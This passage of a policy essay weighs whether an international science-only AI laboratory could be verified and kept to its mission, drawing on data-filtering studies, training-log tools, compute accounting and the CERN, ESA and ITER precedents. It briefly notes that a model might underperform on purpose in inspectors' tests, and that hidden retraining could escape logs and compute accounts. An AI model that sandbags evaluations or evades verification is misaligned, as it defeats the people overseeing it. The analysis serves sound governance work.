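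O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Understanding people is probably more like a general tendency, because a model can learn it from almost any text.

The filtering experiments support a science-only rule for narrow subjects, but they give little reason to think that anyone could remove information about people from internet data. A laboratory would do better to start with an empty dataset and add only approved measurements. A model of particle collisions built this way would also be hard to convert into one that understands people, because it would have to be taught language from scratch, and downloading an open chatbot would be much cheaper.

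### Science-only models can still be dangerous

A protein model can meet the strict definition of science-only AI and still help someone make a virus more dangerous. Its predictions of which mutations a virus could survive are useful for that purpose as well as for vaccine research. To reduce this risk, some developers have left data on viruses out of the training of purely scientific models. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins.

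Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well this works. They trained versions of ESM-2, an older protein model, with and without viral proteins in the training data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

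At the largest size, most of the damage was to predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family barely changed. A government that had approved the filter out of concern about pandemic flu would have gained very little from it.

Restoring the lost ability in the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Most of the protein sequences needed are public. The cost rose with model size, so the ability might be harder to restore in a much larger model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data.

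The tests measured skill with viral proteins, and no benchmark yet estimates the risk of harm from that skill. A treaty could therefore ban "dangerous" biological models without giving inspectors any agreed way to recognise one.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors from the member states would have an easier job than arms inspectors, because their governments would own the laboratory and it would have invited them in. They could start with a data manifest, a list of every file used in training, with a digital fingerprint for each that would no longer match if someone changed the file. A manifest is useful for particle-collision records, which are all alike, but less so for a million scientific papers, because inspectors can't read them all. Inspectors also couldn't use it to find a file that somebody left off the list.

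Finding data that a developer didn't list requires a record of the training itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed that developers prove which data produced a set of weights. One of its checks relies on the fact that a model briefly performs better on examples it has just been trained on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) pointed out that this method doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and nobody knows the data in advance. It also listed as unsolved the problem of proving that a model was not trained on certain data, which a science-only laboratory would have to do.

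Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have made progress on this. Their software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step, and another of the data used in between. It links these into a signed record that is hard to alter afterwards. It also repeats some steps at random to see whether the declared data really produce the recorded change. If the chance of repeating any one step is $p$, and a cheat forges $k$ steps, the random checks miss all of them with a probability of roughly

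$$(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent, a cheat who forges 500 steps has less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping these checks, but one who forges only ten escapes about nine times in ten. Other parts of the system make small forgeries harder.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, a range that would cover many domain models. The method slowed training by at most 19 per cent on a model at the top of that range. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a protected program running on the developer's own computers. That assumption is reasonable for checking an academic paper, but riskier if a cheating developer has help from a national intelligence agency.

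A perfect log also ends when the declared training run ends. If an engineer copied the finished weights and trained them further on another machine, the log would still be correct. Inspectors could use it to show that the altered copy was not the approved model, but only if they found the copy.

Compute accounts are meant to catch hidden runs. Inspectors compare the total computing the laboratory declares with what its chips could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this, including security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between them, and sensors that measure their power use. Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against someone determined to cheat.

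Their methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Restoring Maiwald and colleagues' largest model took up to 20 chip-hours, which a centre with 10,000 chips could supply in about seven seconds. No realistic account would be precise enough to reveal that. Compute accounts could usefully show that the laboratory wasn't secretly training a giant general-purpose model, but not that its small models had stayed within the rules.

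Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which inspectors could set up almost immediately. These work best when many people would have to keep a secret and might not all be loyal to each other. A laboratory with staff from 25 countries would have an advantage here, at least if its staff, like CERN's, answered to the laboratory and not to their governments.

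Ability tests would be a useful final check before release. For a language model, inspectors could test whether it can work out what a character in a story believes, or tell a test from ordinary use. These tests make no sense for a model that reads only detector signals, so the manifest matters more there. A good score would prove that a model had the ability, but a bad score would prove much less, because the inspectors might have asked badly or a model that understood the inspectors well enough might have done badly on purpose. Inspectors should also train a copy further on a small budget, say $1,000, and test it again, since an outsider could do the same.

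### Open release ends control over use

Once the laboratory published a model's weights, it could no longer enforce rules on how the model was used. It could attach a licence that banned weapons work, but it wouldn't know who had broken the terms. The inspectors' certificate would apply only to the original version, and an altered copy could be circulating the next day.

If the laboratory kept the weights and only answered queries, it could refuse some requests and record the rest. But those records would contain scientists' unpublished ideas.

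It would make more sense to decide by subject whether to release a model. Publishing a model of collisions or weather does little harm even if somebody retrains it, so the laboratory could follow CERN's practice and give it to everyone. Models that are good at designing viral proteins could stay on the laboratory's own machines, where only vetted researchers could use them. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and put it in a separate database that only trusted users could connect to the model.

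### Restricting goals instead of subjects

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the bridge powers' blueprint, has proposed a different kind of restriction under a similar name. The "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, could learn about anything, including people, but it would lack agency, meaning goals of its own and the means to pursue them. It would produce theories to explain what it observed and use them to estimate how likely an answer was to be true.

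Bengio's non-profit organisation, LawZero, holds that an AI system can have understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" without any preference about what happens. In July 2026 it published a mathematical argument that developers could train a system to predict honestly without acquiring goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls this argument a safety case. The argument addresses the danger that systems become goal-directed without their designers intending it, which LawZero links to training them to imitate people and to achieve particular outcomes.

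Scientist AI would almost certainly break a strict science-only rule. Bengio and colleagues want it to help researchers and to serve as a guardrail, checking what other AI systems are about to do. It could hardly judge whether an action would hurt people if it knew nothing about them. Their approach would therefore suit medicine and the social sciences, where restricting the AI's subject matter would leave almost nothing to study.

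It would also be harder to inspect. A data manifest can't show whether a system has goals, so inspectors would have to examine how the laboratory trained it and whether the assumptions in the mathematics held in practice. Someone could also turn an honest predictor into a crude agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely produce a given result, then carrying out the answers.

A domain model such as the European weather centre's AIFS can satisfy both restrictions, because it contains no information about people and only predicts the weather. Koukoulopoulos's agents would violate both restrictions.

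## Would a science-only promise survive its members' other interests?

Inspectors can report violations of a laboratory's science-only rule, but its member governments decide whether to keep the rule. CERN has kept its ban on military work since 1954. The European Space Agency (ESA) promised at its founding to work for "exclusively peaceful purposes", but it now runs a security and defence programme without having changed the wording of that promise. An AI laboratory would probably be more like ESA, because governments want many things from AI besides science. A science-only rule could still last, but making it hard to amend would not be enough.

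### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be difficult or damaging to whoever made it. Many of the ministers who sign a treaty will be out of office before the laboratory trains its first large model, so their sincerity does little to make the promise reliable. By then, other people will have acted on it. A chemist may have turned down a company job, and a government may have handed over survey data it would never have given to a defence project.

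A treaty can protect people who rely on the science-only promise by requiring many states to agree to any change. If the laboratory must publish its results and admit inspectors, a breach is easier to notice. Staff who answer to no single government can refuse a minister's private request.

CERN has all of these protections except outside inspection. Its members can amend the ban on "work for military requirements" or the duty to make results "generally available" only if the Council recommends the change and every member state accepts it in writing. The change takes effect thirty days after the last acceptance arrives. The amendments that produced the current text took just over three years, from December 1967 to January 1971.

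CERN's rules against military work and for publishing its results reinforce each other. An army has little reason to pay for research that its rivals can read, and if CERN took on secret work, outside physicists would notice machine time that produced no papers. Those physicists couldn't take a suspected breach to the International Court of Justice, but a member state could if the Council failed to settle the dispute.

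Other parts of CERN's rules are much easier to change. Two-thirds of the members can redefine a research programme or amend the financial protocol. The science-only rule in an AI treaty would therefore be easier to change if the drafters put it in a programme description instead of the article on the laboratory's purpose.

### How much does a veto help?

Suppose a laboratory has 12 members, as CERN did at first, and each independently favours dropping the science-only rule with probability $p$. If a change needs $k$ votes out of $n$, the chance that it passes is

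$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{\,n-j}.$$

With $p = 0.8$, the rule is very unpopular, but it usually survives if changing it requires unanimity. The last column of the table drops the assumption of independence. There, calm periods and crises are equally likely, and each member favours the change with probability 0.65 in a calm period and 0.95 in a crisis, so the average is still 0.8.

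| Voting rule | Votes needed | Chance of dropping the rule, independent members | Chance if a crisis moves all members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 12 | 7% | 27% |
| Two-thirds | 8 | 93% | 79% |
| Simple majority | 7 | 98% | 89% |

It is unrealistic to assume that governments would vote independently, because they belong to the same alliances and react to the same wars. They also bargain, so the other members could offer a reluctant one a new computing centre in return for its vote. As the table shows, this lack of independence matters most under unanimity, where the protection depends on at least one member disagreeing.

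Supporters of the change can also try again. If each of ten attempts had an independent 7 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time. That overstates the danger, since a government that refuses this year will probably refuse next year too, but an election could bring in a government that agrees.

A single member with a lasting reason to object helps a great deal to protect the promise. If one of the 12 had only a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a change, the chance of unanimity would fall from 7 per cent to under 1 per cent. It would take nine more lukewarm members to lower the chance that far.

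The model leaves out the easiest way to drop a rule, which is to keep its wording and agree that it means something else. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this, because conduct that shows the parties agree on a reading counts in interpreting the treaty. No member would object if all 12 governments paid for a chatbot and called it a scientific instrument.

### How ESA came to work on defence

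Formally, ESA's peaceful-purposes clause is as hard to change as CERN's military ban, because every member state must accept an amendment to ESA's convention. But the members can approve an optional programme by a simple majority of all member states, currently 12 of 23. A state that dislikes the programme can stay out of it, so it has less reason to start a dispute by objecting.

By the 1990s, ESA had started to apply the clause less strictly. In 1993, an ESA committee recommended "an open mind" about helping with a satellite surveillance system for the Western European Union, a defence alliance, according to *Space and security policy in Europe*, a report from the EU Institute for Security Studies in about 2003. ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands also tested Helios-1, a military observation satellite.

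In 2000 ESA asked three outsiders, including the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, how it should respond to the EU's new defence policy. They replied that the policy would be incomplete without a space component. *From Venus to Mars*, a critical report by the campaigning research institute TNI, treats their advice as an important step towards military work. According to EUISS, ESA then "officially decided to re-evaluate the legal meaning of its statute". It concluded that it could run programmes for defence and introduced security clearances.

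TNI records that in January 2007 an ESA official told visitors from NATO's defence college that "peaceful" meant "non-aggressive". TNI thought this interpretation was hard to defend, and asked whether ESA would even know if a member used the agency's satellite data to plan an attack.

Large sums came much later. In June 2025 ESA's council passed a resolution that allowed work on a new optional programme, European Resilience from Space (ESA, 2025). Russia's threats to satellites and doubts about American support had changed many governments' minds. In November ministers meeting in Bremen approved €1.35 billion for it over three years, the first ESA money for an initiative to support defence (Breaking Defense, *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative*, 2025). That was about 6 per cent of the €22.3 billion they committed in total.

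ESA (2025) called the mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" a "historic change". Two months later it announced a new directorate whose work would follow ESA members' security and defence priorities. Parsonson reports in *Europe in Space* that when a journalist asked how this fitted the convention, ESA replied that it and its members had "consistently" read the convention as banning only aggression.

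That claim is hard to reconcile with the re-evaluation of about 2003, or with ESA's own description of the 2025 mandate. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson interviewed, gives a more believable history. She said ESA kept out of security and defence in its early years but has read the clause more broadly for at least the past twenty years. She also thinks the broad reading is legally sound, partly because member states have voted for the programmes. ESA therefore seems to have acted lawfully, which is worrying for anyone hoping to rely on a similar clause.

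ESA continued the work in September 2026, when it hired the companies ICEYE and Leonardo to study designs for an EU observation service that will support security and defence from 2028. ESA (2026) describes the programme behind the contracts as dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses.

The new programme hasn't obviously harmed ESA's science. Ministers at Bremen promised to raise the science budget by 3.5 per cent a year above inflation. That budget is compulsory, and the members set it unanimously for five years at a time. Exploration, which is optional, did worse. Governments pledged just over €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion ESA had hoped for, but €167 million to one security element with a target of €100 million.

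Parsonson fears that defence will crowd out missions to the Moon and Mars. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, because exploration still got more than the €2.7 billion it received in the previous period, and ESA may have asked for too much. Ministers will discuss exploration again in Rome on 15 December, according to ESA (2026), though the main funding decisions will wait until 2028.

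### Why CERN's ban held

ESA's rules protect its staff from government instructions in almost the same words as CERN's. They did not stop ESA's drift, because the member states acted together and the staff properly followed the council. Such rules help staff resist a private request from one minister, but they give little protection when the member states all want the same change.

The wording of the two bans differs more. "Peaceful" can mean either non-military or non-aggressive, and governments could pick the meaning that suited them. "Work for military requirements" leaves much less room for interpretation, since a project that a defence ministry orders is military work even if its purpose is defensive. CERN's duty to publish is also broader. ESA must publish scientific results but can share inventions and technical data with member states alone, so it can more easily accept work that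 somebody wants to keep private.

CERN has also faced less temptation to do military work than an AI laboratory would. Its founders chose a subject of little military use, and defence ministries do not seem to have pushed very hard for access to the Large Hadron Collider. Its seventy years of compliance are therefore weaker evidence that a science-only clause would hold at an AI laboratory than they appear to be.

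Politics has also affected who can take part in CERN's work. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and decided not to renew the country's cooperation agreements, which ended in November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their official role in experiments, although CERN kept its agreement with an international nuclear institute at Dubna, near Moscow. These decisions required no change to CERN's convention, which restricts the laboratory's research but doesn't specify which outsiders may join in. A science-only rule would likewise leave governments free to disagree about who could use the new laboratory.

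### Galileo and ITER

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, shows that a promise of civilian ownership does not necessarily prevent military use. European governments presented it as a civilian alternative to the American military's GPS. But in May 2007 ministers from 29 nations unanimously accepted that armed forces could use it, SpaceNews reported. Their resolution stressed only that civilians would own the system, according to FlightGlobal. Galileo has an encrypted service for government-authorised users alongside its open signals, and each country decides whether those users include its army.

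The encrypted service also made membership more contentious. Britain had once opposed military use of Galileo. As it was leaving the EU, the other members refused it full access to the development of the secure service, and in 2018 it gave up on using Galileo for defence. An AI laboratory with a protected section for governments could face similar disputes whenever a member's alliances changed.

ITER's founding agreement requires both the organisation and its members to use whatever they obtain from the project only for peaceful purposes, and it bars them from passing it on for weapons. CERN's ban on military work covers only what CERN does. An AI treaty would need ITER's wider version because every member could take home a copy of the model weights.

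ITER's article is weak because it uses the word "peaceful", which ESA's members found flexible, and because it exempts technology that a country develops independently. It is usually clear who developed a reactor part, but a government that retrained a shared model on its own military data could argue that the result was its own work. The laboratory's treaty would have to cover models derived from its weights, and even then the other members might never learn that such a model existed.

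### What governments want from AI

The proposals openly discuss members' interests beyond science. Abecassis and colleagues even criticise the licence for Meta's Llama models for ruling out most military uses, arguing that defence planners shouldn't depend on software that a foreign supplier can restrict. Governments that agreed would be unlikely to accept a similar restriction on their own laboratory.

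| What members want | The proposals' words | What a strict science-only laboratory could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | "enhancing regional cybersecurity" (CFG) | A little, such as tools that prove software correct |
| Military capability | Fear of "widening gaps in economic and military capabilities" (Abecassis and colleagues) | Quite a lot, unless the treaty also bans military work |
| Competitiveness | "economic competitiveness and growth" (Abecassis and colleagues) | Better drugs, batteries and engineering, but nothing for offices |
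| Sovereignty | "digital sovereignty" (CFG) | Independence in some scientific tools only |

A government could gain military capability from the laboratory without breaking a science-only rule. A model of the airflow around a missile contains nothing about people or AI, so it would meet the strict definition. An army could also use better forecasts and tougher alloys. Keeping the laboratory civilian would require a separate ban on military work.

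Publishing the models would remove much of the military advantage, because every other country would have them too. It would also reduce the commercial advantage, since a European carmaker's competitors in China could use the same battery model. Finance ministers could still decide that cheaper batteries were worth having.

Members' interest in cyber defence is harder to satisfy. A model could learn to check programs by training on formal mathematical proofs, which contain almost no information about people. But defenders also have to recognise fraudulent emails and guess what an attacker will try next, which depends on understanding people. Sovereignty is the interest least compatible with a science-only rule. A hospital or ministry that relies on an American chatbot would still rely on it, because a scientific model, such as one of the oceans, could not replace it.

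CFG anticipates that its proposed laboratory might drift from its mission, as it notes many organisations do. It wants the laboratory to keep an "unwavering focus" on trustworthy AI through its hiring, training and decision-making, and it would make the board of member governments the guardian of the mission. Giving the board that role may be reasonable for a general-purpose laboratory whose mission already includes competitiveness and security. A science-only laboratory with the same arrangement would be relying on the governments most likely to want its mission changed.

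### Would rivals prefer a narrow mission?

Rivalry between governments is a good reason to be more hopeful, because they may prefer a narrow laboratory that threatens none of them. If China, the United States and several European countries shared a laboratory for weather and materials, each could join without much fear of what the others would gain. If someone then proposed adding general-purpose models, each would have to consider how its rivals would use them. At least one would probably refuse, which would block the proposal under a unanimity rule.

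On this argument, allies are worse than rivals at keeping a science-only promise. ESA's members are mostly allies, and they changed their minds together when they felt threatened by the same country. ITER's members include Russia, China and the United States, which would be unlikely to agree on a new military purpose for it. This comparison offers some support for the argument, but fusion reactors also have far fewer military uses than satellites.

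Governments' reluctance to share their most sensitive systems also helps a science-only promise survive. In October 2026 seven EU countries, including France and Germany, asked the EU to refocus its planned European Space Shield on protecting EU satellites and leave military space capabilities under national control, according to Euronews' *Seven EU countries push back against Brussels plans for military space* (2026). If countries feel the same way about military AI, a shared laboratory will face less pressure to do military work than the proposals suggest.

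A science-only promise may not last, because most of AI's value to governments probably lies outside science. A particle accelerator is useful only for physics, so CERN's members gave up no other uses by restricting it to science. Computers that train a model of proteins can also train a chatbot, and a government that has paid for them may not accept that its army and civil service cannot use them. Even if it never tried to change the rule, it might gradually move its best people and money to a national project, giving the laboratory only the minimum.

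This reply is more convincing for members that can pursue general-purpose AI elsewhere. The United States and China already have leading general-purpose models, so they could accept a shared laboratory that did only science. Bridge powers have no such models, and a joint laboratory might be their only realistic chance of building one. They would be the easiest countries to recruit, but also the most likely to want the rule changed. Admitting the United States and China would protect the rule, but the wider membership would bring trouble over chip exports.

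### A clause that covers its own interpretation

An AI treaty could include a mission clause that members can change only unanimously, but ESA's members found ways around such a clause, and the treaty would have to close those routes. Each new programme should need a finding that it falls within the clause, and a simple majority of governments shouldn't be able to make that finding. The treaty could give the task to an independent panel and let any member appeal to a court. It could also let the laboratory's scientists bring complaints, since no member would be likely to challenge a programme that all of them supported.

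The promise should refer to things an outsider can observe. "AI for science" could be stretched as far as "peaceful purposes", because almost any model can help a scientist with something. A list of permitted kinds of data would be much harder to stretch. The promise could also specify who may commission work, so that a defence ministry couldn't order a model by calling it materials research.

Such a list would need updating as science changed, and unanimous amendments are slow. Members could make the list easier to tighten than to loosen. A two-thirds vote could remove a kind of data that turned out to reveal too much about people, while adding a new kind would require every member's agreement. The drawback is that a single government could keep out something harmless and useful, such as data from a new type of medical scan.

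A duty to publish would strengthen the science-only clause, but it would need an exception for dangerous biological models. Governments could abuse a broad exception to hide military work. The laboratory could limit that risk by publishing the existence and purpose of every model it withheld and letting vetted researchers from all member states use those models. A member that wanted a secret advantage over the others would then gain little from the exception.

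### Separate bodies for other uses

Governments could also set up separate organisations for the things a science-only laboratory can't give them. A defence agency or a general-purpose laboratory could use the published scientific models, like anyone else, but would have no claim on the science laboratory's staff, computers or unpublished work. Having these alternatives would remove much of governments' reason to change the science-only rule.

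Europe considered a similar separation for space, with a second agency for security and defence, but decided against it. A study for ESA found it more attractive for ESA to make full use of technology with both civilian and military uses. Two agencies would have duplicated expensive facilities. Parsonson reaches much the same conclusion about Europe today, because the French and German agencies work within national mandates and the EU's own space agency has little technical expertise.

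The argument from expertise is weaker in AI, because governments can hire companies such as Mistral, which already build general-purpose models, without involving a scientific laboratory. The argument from cost is still strong. If half of one body's computers sat unused while another body requested more, a finance minister would ask why the two couldn't share.

One way to resist that pressure is to make each body pay for what it needs. When ESA was planning a system to track objects in orbit, a British official called Williams argued that the European Defence Agency should help fund it if the military needed it, SpaceNews reported. The same principle would keep defence costs out of a science budget, but it could backfire, because a body that helps fund the work usually expects a say in it.

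### Money that stops after a breach

Expelling a member takes a two-thirds majority at CERN, so expulsion works only against a minority. If two-thirds of the members want to break the science-only rule, they are unlikely to expel themselves and might even try to expel the states that object.

A funding clause could work without a majority vote. Members would agree in advance that if independent inspectors found a breach, payments for the programme concerned would stop and would resume only if every member voted for it. In the 12-member model, a government that wanted to keep the rule could then veto the restart of payments without having to persuade any other member to act.

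The clause would have to penalise misconduct without closing the laboratory. If one team's misconduct could put every scientist out of work, inspectors might hesitate to report it, and governments that no longer wanted to fund the laboratory might be too eager to find a breach. Limiting the penalty to one programme and guaranteeing salaries for a year would reduce both problems. Determined members could still fund the forbidden work through a new organisation, but they would have to do so openly and without the laboratory's name.

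The treaty could also limit the laboratory's computing power by capping what it spends each year on chips and rented computers at the amount its domain models need, and by requiring unanimity to raise the cap. With a few thousand chips, the laboratory could train many models of weather, proteins and materials, but it could not keep up with the leading general-purpose models even if every member secretly wanted it to. Members would have to lower the cap regularly, since the same money buys more computing every year, and the cap would not stop the laboratory from training a small language model.
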